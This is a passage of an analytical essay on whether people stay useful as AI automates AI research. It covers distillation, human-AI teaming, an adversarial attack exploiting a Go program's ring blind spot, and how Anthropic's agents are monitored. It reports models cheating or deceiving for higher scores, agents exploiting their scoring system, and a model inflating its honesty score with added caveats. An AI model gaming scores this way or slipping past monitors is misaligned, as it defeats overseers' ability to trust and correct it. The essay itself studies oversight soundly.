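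The system is also slow. It ran about 40 tests a day, while a program can run that many on a piece of code in under a minute. More robots would help, but each needs space, materials and maintenance. Georgescu and Narayanamurti expect that robots will eventually have to learn laboratory skills as doctoral students do, by practising at the bench. That would take time, but it counts against the view that machines can never acquire physical know-how.

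### Copying a skill from one model to another

Each person has to learn a skill separately, even if many others already have it. A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who copies that file to another set of chips and runs it with the same software gets a second model with every skill the first one had, with only tiny differences in how the chips round their calculations. This includes skills nobody has noticed or could describe, as if a laser laboratory could duplicate its whole apparatus, including a short wire that nobody had realized was important.

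Copying weights only works between models with the same design. To move a skill into a different model, a laboratory can use distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs. For each word in a text, the teacher gives a probability for every word that might come next, and training adjusts the student to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −Σ *p*(*w*) × log *q*(*w*)

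Here *p*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for the word *w*, *q*(*w*) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible words. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 60% to "unstable", 30% to "diverging" and 10% to "fine" as the word describing a training run, the student learns that the first two are close alternatives, whereas ordinary text would have contained only one of the three words.

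Distillation transfers only part of the skill, because the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs for a chosen set of examples. The two may behave differently on a rare case missing from those examples, and a small student may lack the capacity to reproduce everything the teacher can do. An outsider who can read the teacher's answers but not its probabilities gets less information from each answer. The method still works well enough to worry companies. Anthropic alleges that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, illicitly trained models on Claude's outputs, according to Transformer.

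Copying changes what Frey has to show. He asks whether know-how can be fully transferred through digital channels, but the evidence from lasers, factories and remote teams is about transfer between people, which has to succeed again for every learner. With AI, the difficult transfer from people to a machine has to succeed only once, because the know-how is then digital and can be copied in full. An AI company could reasonably spend a hundred million dollars teaching a model one trade if it then used a million copies, though spending that much on a single apprentice would be absurd.

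Workers' refusal to share a skill is less effective when many people have it. If a thousand people have the skill, a company needs only a few who are willing to demonstrate it, in any country that allows the recording. Refusal works much better for know-how that a single firm controls.

Some know-how goes out of date, however. Hayek's shipper knows which steamer has room this week, and a model trained on last month's ships would be useless for that. Collins's collective knowledge also changes as the people who share it change their practices. A copied model would therefore need to keep learning wherever it worked. Each copy could do this and send back what it learned for the others to train on, but this takes continuing effort and depends on the people around the machine letting it observe what they do.

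### Whether a shortage of data would hold machines back

Reed and Forethought disagree mainly about how much machines must learn from the world. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but argues that this would not quickly produce a superintelligence good at everything, because a model cannot get good at most things without practice, and the data for that practice does not exist. There is no public archive, as there is for software, of the steps people took to negotiate a ceasefire or raise money for a company.

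People usually reply that future models will learn from far fewer examples, but Reed argues that this does not help if there are none. He also doubts that AI could simulate the missing examples. A simulated customer's preferences are only the simulator's assumptions. Real customers reveal their preferences by what they buy, so the information does not exist until somebody offers them the product. This is Hayek's argument applied to training data. An AI system that improved itself against tests inside a data centre would get better at the tests but might do badly outside it. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

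Forethought agrees that trained models generalise poorly, but says that learning algorithms generalise well. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, yet the same algorithm can learn either game. The Transformer was designed for text but also works for images and sound. Human brains evolved for hunting and gathering but can learn string theory. Automated researchers would therefore look for an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person, develop it on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones. The algorithm would then need only a modest amount of real data to learn a job. If 1,000 people in a job wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, the AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from.

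These examples don't fully support Forethought's argument. Chess and Go have exact rules and a definite winner, so AlphaZero's success at them is weak evidence about tasks that have neither. The Transformer still needed a great many images to learn about images. Human learning is the strongest of the three cases because it shows that efficient general learning is possible, but it evolved in bodies that faced problems in the physical world. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell a good general learning algorithm from a bad one without a similar variety of real problems. Forethought replies that companies, unlike evolution, could directly measure how well an algorithm transfers to new tasks, including some real ones. That seems right, but a company would still have to find those real tasks and wait for the results.

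The two sides disagree less about the research loop itself, where the AI already works in the setting it has to master and a laboratory can study each failure and build training tasks to fix it. Forethought nevertheless expects two delays. First, models know today's methods from millions of human-written explanations and programs, but an AI that invents a new method would have to write this material itself, which would take time. Second, once models are better than the best experts, a laboratory can no longer improve its data by hiring better experts. Forethought would be surprised if these delays more than doubled the length of the explosion.

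That estimate starts from the point at which AI can contribute as much to research as people. Forethought is less confident about AI reaching that point, and says that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because examples of good research judgement are scarce and companies may have to create training data for most parts of the work. Reed told Transformer much the same, adding that some of the know-how is in individual researchers' heads and some depends on studies nobody has run. On this evidence, the need for people's know-how is a serious obstacle to closing the loop, but neither Forethought nor Reed gives a reason to think it is permanent. Both describe people mostly as a source of data, and a company would no longer need them for that once it had the data.

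### Software, chips and robots

Machines still have much more tacit knowledge to acquire in some parts of the economy that an intelligence explosion would draw on than in others.

| | What a model can learn from | How quickly it can practise | What it would probably learn last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | Code, experiment records, corrections by staff | Seconds to weeks, with many copies at once | Judgement about rare and expensive decisions |
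| Chip manufacture | Machine measurements and staff know-how, held by a few firms | Months for a full production cycle | Finding the cause of unfamiliar faults |
| Robotics | Video, demonstrations, simulation | Fast in simulation, real time on real machines | Touch, and coping with unfamiliar surroundings |

Software research needs the least unwritten know-how, because nearly everything it works with is already on a computer and an AI can repeat an experiment exactly by running the same code. Georgescu and Narayanamurti similarly attribute AI's success in mathematics partly to how thoroughly mathematicians write down their work.

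Chip factories are highly automated and have plenty of sensor data. But a wafer of chips can take about three months to pass through production, and a fault may show only at the end. Manufacturers act as if they do not know everything that matters. Intel long followed a policy called Copy Exactly, under which a new factory reproduced everything at the old one that might affect the result, even if nobody knew why it would. When the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC built its first advanced factory in Arizona, it brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan, and in 2023 it blamed a delay of about a year on a shortage of skilled workers. TSMC had all its own documents, so the Arizona case is better evidence for Frey's view than the visits to Ford, although labour unions in Arizona disputed TSMC's explanation.

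Transformer asks Reed about recording everyone at TSMC. He would expect the first months of recordings to fail even if every employee wore a camera, described each step aloud and answered the AI's questions, because nobody has learned how to train on such data. He thinks many small delays like this would add up to several years. TSMC could also refuse to take part. Forethought suggests that a firm might agree to have a model trained on its know-how if only that firm could use it. This would put the skill in digital form and automate the factory without giving the skill to competitors.

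Robots have the most to learn from the physical world. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have taken decades to develop, partly because a car cannot safely learn by crashing repeatedly. Video shows how a technician's hand moves but not how hard it grips. Simulation helps if its builders know which details matter. A fleet of identical robots could share whatever one of them learned, but a worn joint or a different tool can spoil a movement that worked on the first machine.

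A research loop could therefore run for some time on software know-how alone, as long as the chips that already exist were enough.

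## Whether a person and an AI together beat the AI alone

An AI that had all the know-how of its field might still do better with a person than alone. Frey expects it to, because people and machines have different blind spots.

His test requires AI to outperform people who use AI. No AI could pass it if it is taken literally, because people who use an AI can always accept its answer unchanged, so they need never do worse than it does. But people who accept every answer add nothing, and a laboratory could leave them out. People are useful partners only if they and the AI together do better than the AI alone.

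### The condition for a useful partner

Suppose an AI answers a series of questions and a person reviews each answer and may change it. The AI is right with probability *a*. The person corrects a share *d* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its right answers. The pair is then right this often:

pair's accuracy = *a*(1 − *s*) + *d*(1 − *a*)

The first term covers the right answers that survive the review, and the second covers the errors that the person puts right. Subtracting *a* gives the change that the person makes, so the pair beats the AI alone only if:

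*d*(1 − *a*) > *s* × *a*

Take a person who corrects half of the AI's errors (*d* = 0.5) and spoils 4% of its right answers (*s* = 0.04).

| AI's accuracy alone | Errors corrected per 1,000 answers | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 32 | 86.8% |
| 92.6% | 37 | 37 | 92.6% |
| 97% | 15 | 39 | 94.6% |
| 99% | 5 | 40 | 95.5% |

The person is equally skilled in every row, but a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. The person stops helping once the AI's accuracy reaches *d* ÷ (*d* + *s*), or about 0.93. To improve on an AI that is right 99% of the time, this person would have to spoil fewer than about one in 200 of its right answers.

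The condition also shows that the argument about blind spots is incomplete. Separate blind spots make a gain possible, but the person also has to recognise when the AI is the one that is wrong. Suppose that, out of 100 yes-or-no questions, the AI gets 3 wrong and the person gets 20 different ones wrong. They disagree on 23 questions, and the AI is right on 20 of those. Anyone who knew which of them to believe each time would get all 100 right, but without that knowledge the best policy is to believe the AI every time, which gives 97.

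A person can do this even for a very accurate AI if its remaining errors are easy to spot. For example, if an AI system reported that a trivial change had halved a model's error rate, an experienced researcher would suspect that the test questions had leaked into the training data. If the researcher leaves ordinary results alone, *s* is close to zero and the condition can hold at any accuracy short of perfection. But *d* may not stay at 0.5 as AI improves, because developers tend to fix the obvious errors first, leaving the ones that people also miss.

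People can also help if they know something the AI does not, for example that a colleague tried the same idea last year and dropped it. The AI could reason perfectly and still choose badly without that fact. This advantage lasts only while people learn such things before the AI does, so it will end sooner in a laboratory that records more of its work.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which is unrealistic. At 97% accuracy, the person in the table is still worth having if an error they correct would do, on average, at least 2.6 times as much harm as a right answer they spoil. Approving a flawed full-sized training run wastes far more than turning down a good small experiment. A laboratory might therefore sensibly keep asking people about its most expensive decisions after it has stopped asking them about the rest.

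### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed, and the experiments gave 370 comparisons in total. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

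Overall, pairs of a person and an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The pairs beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments in this collection shows the difference well because the researchers kept the screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across tasks.

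| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI alone got 27% of the bird images wrong, and adding a person raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. So people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they introduced any of their own. On the hotel reviews, where people alone did little better than guessing, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

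These experiments are dated, since they mostly used older systems that sorted images or made predictions. In October 2026, the same researchers published a successor that covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and read the studies and extract the numbers, with little human involvement. The agents included 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Again, pairs of a person and an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

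Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis included the AI working alone, and only these bear on Frey's claim. If a company finds that its staff do better with AI, that shows the AI is useful, but not that the staff add anything to what the AI could do alone. Pairs in the analysis outperformed people alone by the widest margin when the AI was the stronger of the two, which suggests that much of the gain came from the AI.

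Neither average settles the question for AI research. Results varied widely between experiments, and many participants were online workers or students without particular expertise. Comparing a person and an AI together with whichever scored higher alone is also slightly unfair to the pair, since luck will have helped the higher scorer. The 2026 analysis included only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so the AI systems in it are mostly older than those laboratories use today. If people's skill has stayed the same while AI has improved, the condition implies that the losses would now be larger.

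In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so the person could overrule the AI even when it was right. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is the most encouraging finding for Frey. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only an association, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

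Dividing the work is also closer to what happens at Anthropic, where people mostly choose the question and Claude carries out the research. The person then does not need to second-guess each answer. But if AI became better at choosing questions too, leaving that choice to people would no longer improve a laboratory's research.

### Chess teams

For years, chess was the standard example of a person and a machine doing better together than either could alone. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a chess program. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without computers. The programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

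In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers, beating grandmasters who also had machines. In a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, Kasparov credited their skill in directing the programs to look deeper at particular positions. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat a strong computer playing alone. The amateurs had to notice where a program's first answer was doubtful, which raises *d* without raising *s*. They could do this without understanding chess better than the programs did.

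Programs then kept improving while people did not, and the best programs are now rated hundreds of points above any human player. A person who overrules a program's move is nearly always wrong. The large freestyle tournaments have died out, so there is little recent evidence directly comparing a person and a program together with a program alone.

Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move, comes closest to a continuing test because its international federation allows them to use programs. Almost all games between the leading players now end in a draw. This suggests that a person with a program is very hard to beat, but a program running alone might be just as hard. Perfect play probably leads to a draw, so a person can add little once programs come close to it.

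Chess therefore supports Frey for the period when programs were strong but still made errors a careful person could detect. That period lasted long enough for people to mistake it for permanent. AI research has no perfect play to approach and no quick way to tell who has won, so human help could remain useful for longer than it did in chess, but we can't estimate how much longer from the chess record.

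### The weakness in Go programs

Frey's own example is Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and later programs were much stronger. But in early 2023, a human player began beating top programs repeatedly.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found the weakness by deliberately searching for it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When planning ahead, it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

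The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass its turn too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained again. This time the adversary learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounded and captured. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring.

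The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Yet the adversary lost to human amateurs, because it had learned little about Go beyond how to beat KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned the method. Without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it a head start of nine stones. A professional with that head start would almost certainly beat anyone. Other players have since used the method against several more programs.

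Frey's summaries make the discovery sound easier than it was. His column, as printed by the Taipei Times, credits an amateur "with modest computing skills", and in the World Economic Forum interview he speaks of amateurs using standard computers. Finding the ring attack took the equivalent of 2,223 days of computing on one specialised chip, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Once a computer had found the attack, Pelrine could carry it out without one.

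#### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to the program's training in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against an improved version of KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three kinds of repair in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

One defence was the developer's method of training KataGo on known examples of the attack. A new adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games with a different trick, which led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. Another adversary used a larger ring to beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched deeply.

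The researchers also had KataGo and the adversary take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat almost every opponent it had faced before. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, won 81% of games against it at a moderate search setting. The researchers then built a Go program with a different kind of network, in case the old design was at fault, but it had the same weakness.

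Most of the successful attacks still involved a ring. People find the variations equally easy to handle once someone explains the idea, while the programs seemed to learn each one almost separately. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program whose only opponent misjudges the same positions may never explore them.

#### Whether the Go case supports Frey

The case is good evidence that a machine can be far better than people on average and still make errors that an amateur could avoid. It also shows that such errors can survive determined attempts to remove them. Both findings support Frey, because a person would remain useful to a very accurate AI if its errors were easy for people to spot.

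However, enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo to practise and analyse games since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. For this error, *d* was close to zero until people learned what to look for from another program, whose blind spots did not overlap with KataGo's.

Pelrine was also playing against KataGo, not with it. A direct test of Frey's claim would compare KataGo alone with KataGo plus a person who could overrule it. By watching for rings, that person could save most games against an opponent who knew the ring attack. But they would hardly ever have a ring to worry about against an ordinary opponent, and could do harm by interfering elsewhere.

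AI research looks more like ordinary play, since nobody is usually trying to make the system fail. But when agents try hundreds of methods and keep whichever an AI judge scores highest, they are searching for the judge's mistakes as well as for good methods, much as the adversary searched for mistakes in KataGo's play. The agents in Anthropic's weak-teacher project similarly exploited their scoring system. A person who checks whether the winning method makes sense could be valuable there, although reviewing work one did not do is also difficult.

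A laboratory could also give that job to a different AI model, as in *AutoAnalysis*, where a model from another family audited the first model's work. But Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families may still make similar errors, and several Go programs built by different teams did lose to the same ring tactic. People learn differently, so they may catch errors that both models miss. Keeping a person is justified only if they catch some of the first AI's errors that every affordable AI reviewer would miss.

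### The human role in the proofs of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic's models solved major problems in mathematics with very different amounts of human help. The clearest case of a partnership is the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved with Claude in November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. These points govern how the prime numbers are spread out, and under the hypothesis, all the ones that matter lie on a single line.

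Since he was a student, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been learning the tools he thought the problem might need. By his account, he saw how two very different ideas fitted together in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude towards a setting in the real problem where they might also combine. Claude then increasingly took the lead. It supplied decisive steps in an area where Alpöge says he has little mastery, and he does not yet understand the whole proof. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he has not revealed his prompts or how much computing power he used, so nobody outside can say exactly who did what, though Claude was clearly not working autonomously.

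An earlier attempt on the same problem had much less guidance. In August, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran numerical tests and checked one another's arguments. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of zeros proven to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

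Alpöge's guidance may explain the difference between partial progress in August and a full proof in November, but Claude's version and the computing power could also have differed. No one has reported giving the November model the same resources but only encouragement instead of guidance. The problem also may not have needed an AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

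The other extreme is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be true. Computer scientists widely believed that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with a method whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens (short pieces of text) with no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

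That is less than half the 31 million tokens Claude used on the zeros of the Riemann function in August, so the lack of a human partner did not make the search especially long. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes another result of this kind, a proof of Valiant's conjecture, which says that a certain simple-looking calculation has no efficient shortcut. The paper credits the discovery to an internal Claude model. Two separate computer programs verified the proof, but Anthropic says no human mathematician has checked it.

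Anthropic reports a similar division of work on Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof Claude translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities, and Claude did the rest in eleven days. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the project is better evidence of Claude's ability to carry out a long task than of its ability to find new ideas.

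These cases refute the claim that an AI always needs a human partner to make a major discovery. They do not show how often an AI succeeds without one, because laboratories have little reason to publish failed attempts. Somebody had also already stated each problem precisely and recognised its importance, so the AI did not need the judgement to choose and define it.

Mathematics also changes the condition for a useful partner. When a computer can check the finished proof, a person's bad suggestion can waste time but cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one unnoticed. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran such a check on all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof. With *s* close to zero, a partner such as Alpöge needs just one good idea among many to be worth having, however capable the AI is. The checker also lets the AI test its own ideas without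 a person. In AI research, no program can certify that a result from a small model will hold in a large one, so a wrong human intervention can do lasting damage, as can a wrong decision by an AI working alone.

Some of the human work on these proofs was meant to help other people understand them. When Alpöge asked Claude to write out the Riemann proof in words, it produced 250,000 pages that he called an "unreadable travesty", and the human work on the 3-SAT paper was also on presentation. If an AI system built its successor, people would need a readable paper to understand what it had done, even though the system could use its own results without one.

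## Whether people can supervise research they no longer do

People who no longer improve an AI's research could still supervise it. Even if the research loop could run without supervisors, it might not be safe to let it.

A small loop already runs almost unattended. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes asking an AI, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could. The AI trained one from scratch after a single request with no technical detail. When Conitzer asked for a better model, the AI tested various changes, apparently with some success. The model was poor because an ordinary user gets little computing power, but the AI needed no help. At the leading laboratories, people still correct agents and approve results, but a company could remove many of these approvals and the work would continue.

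The case for keeping supervisors is therefore mainly about safety. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat or deceive people to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes just makes it cleverer, and Christiano thinks no available remedy is dependable yet. A loop could pass such a fault on, because the faulty system helps to train its successor. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn of this danger in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and add that as people do less of the research, they may lose both the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them.

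### What a supervisor needs

Supervisors control a piece of research only if four conditions hold:

- They can see the work, including the steps that led to the result.
- They understand it well enough to recognise a mistake.
- They have time to judge it before it takes effect.
- They have the power to stop it or undo it.

A supervisor can click "approve" on an AI agent's request without the information, expertise, time or authority needed to supervise the research. Suppose an agent has tested whether a language model learns better when it sees the easy passages first, and asks to train the next full-sized model that way. A supervisor who sees only the agent's summary cannot tell that it left out three runs with the opposite result. One who has the full records may not understand the statistical test. One who understands it may have forty other requests to answer that day, and one with plenty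 of time may find that only an executive can delay the training run.

Sarah Sterz and colleagues, who analysed effective oversight in 2024, add that supervisors need suitable intentions. An employee whose bonus depends on the launch date could meet all four conditions and still let a bad run go ahead.

Laboratories sometimes use their power to undo work. In February 2026, Anthropic threw away three days of a training run for Mythos Preview, according to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026). The model had been writing code comments to a reviewer who did not exist, and it had raised its honesty score by adding caveats.

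Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI looked in the public disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found no named person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model. The researchers analyzed the disclosures using safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants. They found one named role that could approve a model for temporary use before an audit was complete, but none that could withdraw that approval. Somebody inside each company may well have these powers, but outsiders cannot check.

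### From doing the work to overseeing it

Arvind Narayanan, who gave the AI as Normal Technology keynote, expects human work to shift towards oversight. He compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. In AI research, he thinks people will spend less effort building systems and more evaluating them and deciding where the field should go, because AI does best at tasks whose results are easy to check, and good evaluation is not one of them. Anthropic similarly predicts that under full recursive self-improvement, people would put most of their effort into overseeing and verifying a "virtual lab" run by AI.

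A crane operator meets all four conditions. The operator watches one load, knows how it should move and can stop it at once. Narayanan does not assume that AI researchers will be in the same position. He warns of a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they have not mastered and then lose what little skill they had. He therefore recommends mastering a task before handing it over. He also opposes automating peer review because it would give AI systems control over the direction of research.

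The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty for industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to. The operators keep the rest, which tends to include the hardest cases, and also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Automation makes people worse at this remaining job. Operators who rarely run the plant by hand lose the skill, yet they have to take over when the plant behaves abnormally, which takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge pointed out that the first operators of automated plants had learned by running plants manually, and that their successors would not have. She also noted that people cannot keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens. If a computer is used because it decides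 better or faster than a person, the person cannot check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge suggested giving operators regular turns at manual control, or practice on a simulator. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice. A laboratory could similarly have researchers run some experiments without AI, though this would slow its work.

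AI laboratories still have an equivalent of Bainbridge's first operators in their senior researchers, who learned by writing code and running experiments themselves. There is some evidence that newcomers will learn less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on programmers learning to use an unfamiliar software library. Programmers who had AI help ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults, which are all skills needed to review AI-written code. On average, they were not significantly faster. Because the experiments tested people learning something new, they are weaker evidence that experienced researchers are losing skills they already have.

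Losing a skill does not always matter. Few programmers can read the machine code their compilers produce, and software has not suffered much, because compilers follow exact rules and rarely make mistakes. An AI agent, however, has to interpret vague requests, and it can misunderstand them in ways nobody has seen before. Until agents are about as dependable as compilers, somebody needs to be able to read what they write.

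### Over-reliance on automated advice

Even skilled people tend to trust a machine that is usually right. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students did a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to report. They also followed its advice when it was wrong, even though fully reliable instruments in front of them showed something different. Psychologists call this automation bias. Earlier work by Mosier and colleagues, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, found that people who feel accountable for a decision check the machine more and show less bias.

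Conitzer asks whether a judge deciding on bail would ever go against an AI system that labels the defendant "high-risk". He argues that if experienced judges defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar setting, people will find it very hard to resist a superhuman AI that vouches for an even more capable successor.

Judges are less deferential than this suggests. In a 2018 study of Kentucky, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges often departed from the recommendation attached to a defendant's risk score. They may not have been right to do so, but they had their own view of the case, based partly on information not in the score.

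Reviewers of AI research often lack such an independent view. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers point out, according to Help Net Security, that an agent hands over its code together with its own account of what it did and why. Even good reviewers tend to accept the purpose stated in that account. Over some months, the agents' code, tests and documentation also come to make up much of the codebase, which reviewers use to judge what is normal. If the agents consistently miss a certain kind of error, their tests can miss it too. A laboratory could reduce the problem by having reviewers form a view of the code before they read the agent's explanation, but this takes longer.

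### The review bottleneck

Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck as Claude writes more of the company's code. It expects that once AI-written code is as good as human-written code, people will stop writing code and only review it. A growing queue of unreviewed code slows the work and gives a laboratory a reason to review less carefully.

The problem extends beyond code. MINT Research reports that by the spring of 2026, Anthropic was receiving new training environments (the practice tasks from which models learn) faster than it could vet them, and suspicious cases were waiting for a person to review them. About 70% of researchers at OpenAI use four or more agents in their work, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026). OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has written, "I myself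 barely look at raw code anymore."

Public evidence on how reviewers respond comes from open-source software. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes at 224 organisations with AI projects, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the second quarter of 2026. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. But per thousand lines of code, human reviewers wrote 46% as many comments as in early 2024, and 36% as many on changes with signs of AI use. Accounts that automatically submit very large numbers of changes received the least review.

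These figures are consistent with people doing about as much reviewing as before but spreading it over far more code. If a contributor submits 2.8 times as much code and each line receives 46% as many comments, the total number of comments is about 1.3 times what it was. This calculation is rough because it combines different kinds of average, and comments are an imperfect measure of attention. Reviewers may comment less on each line because the code is better, or because an AI reviewer has already pointed out the mistakes.

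AI review catches errors that people miss. Anthropic looked back at past failures of its claude.ai service and found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. Engineers whom the company considers among the best in the world at this work had missed all of the bugs. The AI reviewer would have missed the other two-thirds too, so a laboratory has good reason to use AI review but not to rely on it alone.

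### Who supervises Anthropic's agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports how the company monitored them.

| Stage | Who checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before each action | AI monitor | More than 1 billion decisions checked in August, about one in 47,000 blocked |
| After the actions | AI monitor | About 100,000 transcripts flagged each week |
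| Further review of flagged transcripts | AI | About 50 cases a week passed to people |
| Final review | People | About 50 cases a week |

A transcript is the record of what an agent did, and people see about one in 2,000 of those that a monitor flags. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the monitor flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. If both figures describe the same stage, the agents produce between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and people read at most about one in a million.

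Hiring more reviewers would not help much. If a person needed half an hour for each flagged transcript, reading all 100,000 would take 50,000 hours a week, the full-time work of 1,250 people. Cybersecurity teams already have a milder form of the problem. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of those working in security operations centres experience burnout.

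In Anthropic's system, AI monitors supervise individual actions. Human reviewers get the cases that the monitors rate as most serious, so they seldom see a case that the monitors wrongly cleared. People supervise more fully when they decide what the agents should work on, approve important results and choose what the monitors look for.

The human reviewers can only be as useful as the earlier stages allow. The chance that a serious problem in the agents' transcripts reaches a person who recognises it is:

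chance = *f* × *r* × *h*

Here *f* is the share of serious problems that the monitor flags, *r* is the share of those that the next AI review passes on, and *h* is the share of those that people recognise. If these shares are 90%, 80% and 95%, people recognise 68% of the serious problems. Perfect human reviewers would raise this only to 72%, so better monitors would help far more.

People could also read a random sample of the transcripts that no monitor has flagged. This would reveal common failures but not rare ones. If reviewers read *n* random transcripts and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of problems is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Reading 50 a week for a year gives *n* = 2,600 and a limit of 0.12%. With 50 million transcripts a week, up to about 58,000 of them could still contain a problem.

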